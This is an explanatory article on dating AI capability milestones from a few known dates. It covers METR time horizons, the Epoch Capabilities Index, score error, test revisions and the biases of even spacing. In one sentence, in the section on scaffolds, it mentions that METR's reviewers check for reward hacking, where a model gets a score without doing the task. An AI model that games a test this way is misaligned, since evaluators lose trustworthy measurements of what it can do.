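# Estimating dates for AI capability milestones from a few known dates when progress rates differ

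## The task: a few known dates and many missing ones

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often work from a list of milestones. A milestone is a stated level of AI capability, such as doing an hour of a programmer's work, and its date is the day some system first reaches that level. A few dates are known because a company released a model and somebody tested it. The forecaster has to estimate the rest from these. Geologists face the same problem when dating layers of sediment, as do biologists when dating the branches of evolutionary trees, and both fields have checked their methods against known dates. For AI timelines, no published study appears to have tested the simplest method, even spacing, which puts equal time intervals between the undated milestones.

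### Five milestones, two dates

Take an invented example. A forecaster lists five kinds of software work, from easiest to hardest:

- A: write a short script that tidies a data file
- B: fix a bug in an unfamiliar program
- C: add a feature to a large program
- D: rebuild a slow program so that it runs many times faster
- E: carry a three-week project from start to finish

Public AI models first managed A on January 1, 2024 and C on July 1, 2025. A and C are the anchors, the milestones whose dates the forecaster treats as known and uses to estimate the others. It is now December 2026, and B, D and E each lack a date for a different reason.

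B lies in the past, but nobody tested for it at the time. Estimating a date between two anchors is interpolation, and the anchors limit the error because, if the order is right, B fell somewhere in those 18 months. Sometimes the forecaster can go back and test the old models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, ran models as old as GPT-2, from 2019, on tasks assembled years later. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so they tested a substitute that the company advertised as equivalent.

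Missing dates have to be calculated. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, the host asked Rein, a METR researcher, when models could first do a data-parsing task of up to about 15 minutes. Rein started from the current level of two hours, halved it for every seven months he went back, and arrived at the middle of 2023. However, getting from two hours to 15 minutes takes three halvings, or 21 months, which gives December 2023.

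D has already happened inside a company that has not announced it. Somebody there knows the date, but outsiders see a later release or nothing at all. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and identified three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Hidden models can also change the apparent speed of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but the internal models rule this out. (RSI is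 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The forecaster therefore knows that D happened no later than today, and needs some estimate of how long companies hold models back.

E has not happened, so the forecaster knows only that its date is later than today. Estimating that date means extrapolating beyond the last anchor, with no later anchor to keep the error from growing.

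### Why the order is not enough

If we assume the milestones are evenly spaced, we can estimate all three missing dates. A and C are two steps and 18 months apart, so each step takes nine months. That puts B on October 1, 2024, D on April 1, 2026 and E on January 1, 2027.

Nothing in the list supports those dates. If B is harder than A and easier than C, it could arrive a week after A or a week before C. Worse, the estimates depend on how many milestones the forecaster happens to list. If the forecaster adds one more between A and B, each step shrinks to six months. The estimate for E then moves to July 1, 2026, which has already passed without E, though nothing about AI has changed. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, from the EA Forum, describes the same problem with ranking models. A laboratory adds one rank if it holds back a single strong model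 until January 2027, but a hundred if it releases the same progress as a hundred small upgrades.

What the forecaster needs is a capability scale, a measure on which milestones stand at distances from one another as well as in order. The progress rate is then the distance covered per unit of calendar time, and the date of any milestone follows:

date = anchor date + (distance from the anchor ÷ progress rate)

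Two anchors give an average rate of progress for the time between them. Using that rate to estimate any other date assumes that the rate held steady, and every estimated date depends on some assumption like this. The rate must also come from the lineage whose dates are being estimated. A lineage is a line of systems linked by descent or method, such as one developer's models or the models that anyone can download. If one company's model reached milestone A and another company's reached milestone C, the rate between those anchors doesn't describe either company's progress.

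### The time horizon

Two published scales supply distances between AI capability levels. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an AI system will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

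The calculation starts with how long people take to complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Where several people succeeded at a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which limits the effect of one slow worker. For example, times of one, one and eight hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of 3.3 hours.

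Next, each AI system attempts every task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as the human time grows. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to that decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is exactly 50%. Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.6. The chance of success is then 77% on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one. It is 80% on a 24-minute task, so the system's 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

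Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a milestone needs its success probability stated. They also measured a doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles, of about seven months. At that pace, a fivefold gap would put the milestone "two-hour tasks at 80%" about 16 months after "two-hour tasks at 50%".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human baseline is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. The paper also cautions that a 50% horizon does not mean the AI has a 50% chance of success on every task. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about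 a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Forecasters normally measure distance on this scale in doublings. Suppose the five invented milestones have the task lengths below. Four doublings separate A from C, so each doubling took four and a half months.

| Milestone | Task length | Doublings after A | Date by even spacing | Date by equal time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (anchor) | 15 minutes | 0 | January 1, 2024 | January 1, 2024 |
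| B | 30 minutes | 1 | October 1, 2024 | mid-May 2024 |
| C (anchor) | 4 hours | 4 | July 1, 2025 | July 1, 2025 |
| D | 8 hours | 5 | April 1, 2026 | mid-November 2025 |
| E | 128 hours | 9 | January 1, 2027 | mid-May 2027 |

B and D move four and a half months earlier, and E moves four and a half months later. The new dates are still based on a steady rate of progress. If progress after C ran at half the earlier speed, E would move to April 2029.

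The estimated dates also depend on counting progress in doublings. Counting in minutes instead would put B in early February 2024 and E about 50 years after C. METR's measurements favour doublings, since an exponential trend fits the record from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear trend does. But some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that could bend, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On this evidence, B, which is at the edge of the 2-to-30-minute range, probably came sooner after A than the table shows.

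The scale also changes when METR changes the tasks. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

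### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the other scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and any one of them is informative only for a while. Early models all score near zero on it, later ones all score near 100%, and nobody may ever have run two models from different years on the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by linking, which means converting scores from one test to the scale of another. Their formula is close kin to METR's:

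expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

To see how the overlap works, suppose every slope is 0.1. An old model scores 50% on a medium benchmark and a new model scores 73%, so the new model's capability is 10 points higher. The new model scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above the new model's capability and 20 above the old model's. The formula then predicts that the old model would score 12% on the hard benchmark, though nobody tested it there. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, estimating the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores.

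Slopes differ between real benchmarks. In Epoch AI's comparison of two equally difficult ones, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, and gives each remaining model a score with a 90% interval.

The numbers have no natural zero or unit, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences are meaningful, and Epoch intends a 10-point gap to mean the same anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, Epoch found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, A and C in the example are 20 points apart, as are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

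Equal gaps on a capability scale may not represent equal differences in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI's distances depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from shift and stretch. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. The essay also objects to time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so in minutes, that one update added more than all the progress from the dawn of computing to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the update added about 1.3, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

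The essay is right that neither scale can establish how big a leap in "true" capability was. Estimating dates only requires a scale on which progress follows a regular pattern over time. A forecaster can test for that pattern using the known dates, and the test is fair because neither METR nor Epoch uses release dates to compute its scores. The test needs at least three known dates, because a straight line passes through any two points on any scale.

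### Who makes these estimates

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for the research institute RAND. The methods they found include academic surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets, models based on trends in computing power, and extrapolations of measured trends by groups such as METR and Epoch AI. They advise governments to revise their plans in response to observable triggers, such as AI systems becoming able to complete multiweek software projects on their own. That trigger is very nearly milestone E, and an agency that wants to know how long it has must estimate its date. Companies set similar thresholds for themselves. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's plan to monitor its own AI development and strengthen its protection against theft by the time AI lets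 it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. After METR's investigation put the speed-up at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold.

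## Fixing the known dates

Any error in a known date carries over into every date calculated from it. Before estimating anything, the forecaster has to write down exactly what a system achieved, decide which day counts, and put an interval around that day if nobody observed the system reaching the milestone.

### Stating what a system achieved

An anchor should be specific enough that two people working separately would give it the same date. For example, it could be "a public model completes two-hour software tasks with 50% success on METR's Time Horizon 1.1, within METR's usual limits on time and text", rather than "AI can do two-hour tasks", which is too vague. METR introduced version 1.1 of the test in January 2026.

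The kind of task can affect a milestone's date more than any other part of its definition. A January note from METR (2026) reports that time horizons are about the same in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons double every 131 days, METR's revised estimate for the period since 2023, models reach a given task length on screen work about 1.9 to 2.4 years after they reach it in programming. The required success rate has the next largest effect, since raising it from 50% to 80% can delay a milestone by more than a year.

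The resources a model is given can also affect its result, and they are easier to overlook. A model attempts METR's tasks inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results. METR chooses each model's scaffold after trials on a separate set of tasks, then lets the model work up to a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the task, and correct the results. When METR ran the same tasks on two software platforms, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old platform to 6.0 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old platform in a task-by-task comparison.

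### Choosing the day

A single model can have half a dozen dates. Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. In its system card, the company's report on its tests of the model, Anthropic writes that it reviewed an early version for 24 hours before opening it to wide internal use on February 24, 2026. It announced the model publicly six weeks later, on April 7. METR tested an early version in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and added the result to its chart on May 8.

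The score and the date have to belong to the same version of the model. Developers save snapshots during training, and later snapshots are usually more capable. Alexander Barry points out in an online comment that the snapshot METR tested seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on April 7. Pairing METR's score with the April date would therefore treat an earlier snapshot's ability as that of the launched model.

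"Public release" also needs a definition. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a few partners, so it does not count if the milestone requires a model that anyone can use. Anthropic later released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and goes only to trusted partners. A cybersecurity milestone could so have one date for the partners and a later date, or none, for everyone else.

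Which date to use depends on the forecast. The date of internal use is best for forecasting how fast AI speeds up AI research, because that is when staff start working with the model. Public release is better for forecasting effects on customers or employment. The end of training is closer to when the capability first existed, but outsiders rarely learn that date.

The forecaster should use the same kind of date for every anchor. If companies always held models back for six weeks, public dates would all be six weeks late and the progress rate would still be right. But if two models came out a year apart and the forecaster dated the first by its public release and the second by its internal use, the gap would shrink by six weeks and the rate would be 13% too high. The choice of date also affects measured acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR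 put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times with unreleased models included, against 1.7 in an earlier system card.

### Recording an interval

Capability rises in steps as new models are released, so a model rarely matches a threshold exactly. The date of a crossing is best recorded as an interval, from the release of the last model clearly below the threshold to the release of the first model clearly above it.

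One example milestone is 50% success on two-hour tasks, as measured by METR's Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is 60 minutes, with a 95% interval of 32 to 106 minutes, so that model was clearly below two hours. The estimate for o3, released that April, is 121 minutes, but the interval runs from 74 to 201. GPT-5, released in August, has an estimate of 214 minutes and a lower limit of 117, just under two hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, is the first model in METR's comparison whose whole interval, 170 to 729 minutes, is above two hours. A forecaster who needs one date can use April 2025, when the best estimate first passed two hours, but should record the range of possible dates as February to November.

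Untested models add to the uncertainty. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A forecaster can estimate a score for an untested model, but should not use that estimate as an anchor.

Near the top of its range, a test may give only a lower limit. METR estimated the early Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1. That result is good evidence that a model could do eight-hour tasks by March 2026, but it can't show when models could first do 30-hour tasks.

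### Turning score error into date error

An error in a score becomes an error in a date once the forecaster states a doubling time:

date error = doubling time × log₂(higher estimate ÷ lower estimate)

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. That is a factor of 13.2, or 3.7 doublings. A given error in the score causes a smaller error in the date when progress is faster. At the 89 days per doubling that METR measured since 2024, 3.7 doublings take about 11 months. They take 16 months at 131 days per doubling, and two years at the 196 days that METR measured over the whole period since 2019.

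The interval is asymmetrical. Suppose the forecaster uses Opus 4.6 to date the 12-hour milestone to February 2026. If the model's true horizon was 5 hours, the milestone was still 1.3 doublings away and came in July 2026. If the true horizon was 66 hours, a steady trend would have passed 12 hours in March 2025. But the best models in early 2025 had horizons of about an hour, and the upper limit for GPT-5 in August was 8 hours. These measurements rule out most of the early side and leave an interval from about August 2025 to July 2026.

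The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few tasks were left to show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) tried several other changes. The table converts their effects to dates at 131 days per doubling.

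| Change to the Opus 4.6 estimate | Effect on the horizon | Doublings | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task added or removed | Anywhere from 8 to 20 hours | 1.3 | 6 months |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 12 hours to 7.2 hours | 0.7 | 3 months |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 12 hours to 9 hours | 0.4 | 8 weeks |
| Correct an error in the curve fitting | Up to 20% lower | 0.3 | 6 weeks |

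In the third row, doing better on easy tasks counterintuitively lowers a model's 50% horizon, because METR's curve doesn't easily fit a model that occasionally fails a trivial task. The curve flattens to allow for those failures, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon. METR actually made the correction in the last row, in March 2026, and for the most affected models its effect was equivalent to the time between Mythos Preview's internal use and its announcement.

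Neighbouring models share much of this error. If the test contains long tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every recent model scores too high. METR therefore finds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The shared error affects the estimated date of a threshold more than the distance between two recent anchors.

### When the test changes

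For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It then re-estimated 14 models. Here are five of them:

| Model | Original horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
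| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models were the same, but the older ones now scored lower and the newer ones higher. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR notes that the new figure lies within the old 95% interval, but it is close to the lower end, which was 129 days.

The revision of the test changes some of the known dates. The first model to pass a time horizon of two hours was GPT-5, in August 2025, on the original test, but o3, in April 2025, on Time Horizon 1.1.

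Revising the scores also moves every date calculated from them. Suppose the anchors are the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 29 months apart, and the forecaster wants a date for the three-week (128-hour) project in the earlier example. On the original scores, the two models are 4.7 doublings apart, so each doubling took 6.2 months. The project is another 5.8 doublings beyond GPT-5, which gives August 2028. On the revised scores, the models are 5.9 doublings apart, so each doubling took 4.9 months. The project is then 5.2 doublings beyond GPT-5, which gives September 2027. The forecast is 11 months earlier, although neither release date has changed.

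GPT-4's large drop probably occurred because all four GPT-4 estimates in the table lie in Nguyen and Fithian's flat range of 2 to 30 minutes, where a slight change in a model's success changes its horizon a lot. Estimates in this range are therefore weak anchors. On Time Horizon 1.1, the safest thresholds are between 30 minutes and 16 hours.

The forecaster should also avoid combining scores from different versions. METR combined them for its longest trend because it had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weak evidence that the revision did not change the long trend, because both calculations use the same first three points. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, changed the tasks again, so forecasters now need to give the version number even for a score from early 2026.

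### Joining scores from different tests

If the known dates come from two versions of a test, the forecaster needs systems that have been tested on both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how many such systems there are. Costa first tried to forecast AI milestones from public records, but concluded that the records couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026.

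Seven models had scores on both METR versions. Costa plotted the new scores against the old ones, both in doublings, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision changed every model's score by the same number of doublings, which would shift thresholds but not rates. The slope was 1.206, so two models one doubling apart on the original test are about 1.2 doublings apart on the revised one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's 131. But the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which corresponds to doubling times from 162 down to 119 days.

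Costa calculated that links with as few as seven shared systems can reliably detect only a stretch or squeeze of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take 31 shared systems for METR's two versions and 23 for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Both figures assume that the extra systems would be as noisy and as widely spread in ability as the existing ones. Choosing systems from across the whole range of ability could reduce the number needed. At 131 days per doubling, an undetected 10% error would shift a date five doublings away by about two months.

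In the MMLU comparison, whether the scale appears to change also depends on how the analyst expresses the scores. The slope between the two tests is 1.312 in raw percentages, which looks like a change of scale. After a logit transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the slope is 0.976, which looks like almost no change.

Forecasters who want to place milestones by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, have even less data. Only seven of Costa's 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Developers had kept compute secret for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had a time horizon, partly because Costa used Time Horizon 1.1. METR measured DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and other open-weight models on the original version in 2025, according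 to its log.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%) came from METR. If METR's long tasks are easier than their stated lengths suggest, all 52 results are likely to be off in the same direction. Collecting more METR results wouldn't reveal this error, but an anchor from another organisation might.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who selected the systems partly for their usefulness to the planned forecast. The percentages describe only those systems, and a different selection could give a different share for METR. Costa also fits the line as if the original METR scores were exact. Random error in those scores would tend to make the slope too low, so the true stretch may be somewhat larger.

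### Whether METR's tasks are representative

The most serious objection to METR anchors concerns the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measurements are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer scores every task, the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it, and nobody else is involved. In METR's original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks.

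Witkin also objects to the human times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates about three successful attempts per task. METR paid testers by the hour, which rewards slow work, though it also paid bonuses for speed. Witkin also matched 35 groups of tasks to METR's records and found that 11 had public solutions, which models could have memorised during training.

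METR concedes much of this. In its January note, it lists unrealistic tasks as one of the method's limits and says top engineers would be faster than its testers. In its March note, it estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert guesses it had to rely on for some tasks fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths are such guesses. Memorisation looks like a smaller problem, because leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, but the model is generally strong at the kind of optimisation work those tasks involve, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

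The effect on milestone dates depends on whether the bias is constant. If METR overstates every horizon fourfold, each real-world milestone arrives two doublings later than forecast from METR's data, or about nine months at 131 days per doubling. The measured progress rate is still correct. If the overstatement grows, the rate is wrong too. For example, if the overstatement rises from twofold to eightfold over two years, METR would measure 5.6 doublings when only 3.6 had happened, and the real doubling time would be 204 days.

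OpenAI's internal data suggest that the overstatement is large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. In August 2025, METR had already put the task length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time at more than three and a half hours. On this comparison, AI performance on real research work is more than a year behind performance on METR's tasks. The kind of work also matters a lot, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

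It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's success rates over a longer period suggest faster growth. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, provided the mix of tasks stayed similar. The differences in success rate between the two task lengths imply a success curve with a slope of roughly 0.6, on which the horizon doubled about twice, close to METR's rate. The evidence for a delay is therefore stronger than the evidence for a slower rate.

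METR defends its rate on similar grounds. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a bias that grew with task length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. This defence is weaker for recent years, when measured progress depends on the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR has also begun testing work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

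### Checklist for accepting an anchor

1. **Statement.** Does it name the kind of task, the threshold, the success rate, the test version, and the scaffold and limits? If two readers could date it differently, rewrite it.
2. **Snapshot.** Does the score belong to the version of the model that has this date? If the tester used an earlier snapshot, use that snapshot's date.
3. **Kind of date.** Do all the anchors use internal use, or all public release? If the only available date is of another kind, widen the interval by the likely delay.
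4. **Range.** Is the threshold where the test works well? For Time Horizon 1.1, that means 30 minutes to 16 hours.
5. **Interval.** Which was the last model clearly below the threshold, and which was the first clearly above it? Allow for capable models that nobody tested.
6. **Date error.** How many months is the score error worth, and at what doubling time? If two anchors' intervals overlap, don't use the pair to calculate a rate.
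7. **Common scale.** Do all the scores come from one version? If not, find systems tested on both, and carry the uncertainty of the conversion into the date.
8. **Source.** Who ran the test, and has anyone else measured the same ability? Count several results from one set of tasks as one source.
9. **Relevance.** Does the forecast concern work like the test's tasks? If it concerns messier work, look for an anchor measured on that work before adding a delay to this one.

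## Spreading the missing dates evenly, and the direction of the error

The quickest way to fill in a missing date is to divide T, the time between the two anchors, into equal parts. This rule has three forms, which differ in what gets the equal parts.

- Equal time per milestone. If n undated milestones lie between the anchors, the i-th falls at T × i/(n + 1). The forecaster needs to know only their order.
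- Equal time per unit of score. A milestone with score x falls at T × (x − x₀)/(x₁ − x₀), where x₀ and x₁ are the anchors' scores. The units could be ECI points or minutes of time horizon.
- Equal time per doubling. The milestone falls at T × log(x/x₀)/log(x₁/x₀).

Each form assumes a constant rate of progress but measures progress differently, so they rarely agree. Progress that is steady when measured in doublings speeds up when measured in minutes. It is steady in milestones only if the forecaster happens to have picked milestones that are the same number of doublings apart.

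### The case for even spacing

Equal time per milestone has a sound mathematical defence, although it looks like the crudest form. If milestones arrive at random at a constant average rate, and n of them arrived between two anchors separated by time T, each is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval. If the interval is bent into a circle so that the two anchors meet, the circle has n + 1 points on it, and by symmetry the gaps between neighbours all have the same average length. Each gap therefore averages T/(n + 1), and the i-th milestone is on average i/(n + 1) of the way along.

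In the invented example, milestone B fell somewhere in the 18 months between A and C, so the halfway date of October 1, 2024 is the right average. But it is a poor guide to the actual date, which has a standard deviation of 5.2 months and an 80% range from late February 2024 to early May 2025. Adding more undated milestones narrows the range only slowly. If B were the middle one of three undated milestones, its standard deviation would still be 4 months.

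B's estimated date depends on which milestones the forecaster lists. Adding one between A and B, for example, moves the estimate from October 2024 to January 2025. The defence justifies this shift if milestones arrive at random, because B probably came later if something else had to come first. This holds even for an incomplete list, as long as the listed milestones are a random selection. But forecasters don't choose milestones at random. Someone who knows a lot about bug fixing might list six kinds of it between A and B, so the estimate's dependence on the list is still a flaw.

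The defence gives much less precise dates beyond the last anchor. When arrivals are random, the standard deviation of the wait for the next milestone equals the average wait. At an average of nine months per milestone, E should come 18 months after C, but the standard deviation is nearly 13 months even if the forecaster knows that average exactly.

Real milestones were also probably less regular than an evenly spaced schedule. Suppose three undated milestones divide 24 months into four gaps. The gaps average six months, but if the milestones fell at random within that period, the shortest gap would average 1.5 months and the longest 12.5. The schedule as a whole is therefore very unlikely, even if each date in it is the best single guess.

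### How a change of pace biases the dates

The defence depends on a constant average rate. Suppose instead that progress runs at rate r₁ from the first anchor until time s, and at rate r₂ from then until the last anchor at time T. The total distance is:

L = r₁s + r₂(T − s)

A milestone at distance c that came before the change really arrived at time c/r₁. Even spacing uses the average rate, L/T, and puts it at cT/L. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

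estimated date − true date = c(T − s)(r₁ − r₂) / (r₁L)

Every term except r₁ − r₂ is positive, so the estimate is too early if progress sped up (r₂ > r₁). The error grows with c, so it is largest for a milestone that arrived just as the pace changed. Estimates for later milestones are still too early, but the error shrinks to zero at the last anchor.

Now take a milestone at distance d beyond the last anchor, and suppose that the new pace continues. It arrives at T + d/r₂, but even spacing puts it at T + dT/L:

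estimated date − true date = ds(r₂ − r₁) / (r₂L)

The sign of the error has reversed, so after a speed-up the estimated future dates are too late. The error grows in proportion to d, so it has no upper limit.

For example, suppose the anchors are two years apart, and the time horizon doubles every six months in the first year and every three months in the second. That makes six doublings, at an average of four months each. The milestone two doublings after the first anchor arrived in month 12, but even spacing puts it in month 8, four months early. If the second-year rate continues, a milestone three doublings beyond the last anchor will arrive nine months after it, but even spacing puts it at 12 months, three months late.

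A slowdown reverses both errors. If the fast year had come first, the milestone reached in month 12 would have been four doublings above the start. Even spacing would put it in month 16, four months late. The next three doublings would take 18 months, but even spacing would predict 12, so the forecast would be six months early.

On a graph of capability against time, even spacing is a straight line through the two anchors. If progress keeps accelerating, the real curve is below that line between the anchors and above it afterwards. Even spacing therefore dates milestones too early between the anchors and too late after them. This holds whether progress speeds up gradually or suddenly. If the pace rose and then fell, the direction of the error can differ from one milestone to the next.

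The error between two anchors does have a limit. If the fastest rate in the gap was k times the slowest, no date can be wrong by more than:

T × (√k − 1) / (√k + 1)

An evenly spaced date is wrong by at most 17% of the gap between the known dates if the fastest rate of progress was no more than twice the slowest, 33% if it was no more than four times the slowest, and 50% if it was no more than nine times. These limits hold however many times the rate changed.

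A capability scale with uneven units has the same effect as a change of pace. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI systems as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, a range of almost four doublings. At five months per doubling, even spacing would spread those task lengths over nearly 20 months, but a steadily improving system would pass through them much faster. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length above about 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. It could rise unusually slowly or steeply there, so a forecast in doublings assumes a steady scale as well as a steady pace.

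### When lineages progress at different rates

Rates also differ between lineages at the same time. Suppose two developers' models start with the same time horizon, which doubles every four months for one developer and every eight for the other. The milestone is six doublings away, so the fast developer reaches it in 24 months and the slow one in 48. Their average rate is 0.1875 doublings per month, which puts the milestone at month 32. A forecaster who uses that average for both developers puts the fast one's date eight months too late and the slow one's 16 months too early.

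Many milestones concern the first system anywhere to do something. In this example, the fast developer reaches the milestone first, in month 24, and an estimate based on the average lineage is eight months late. The gap usually widens with more developers, because each one adds another chance of an exceptionally fast lineage, while the average may hardly change.

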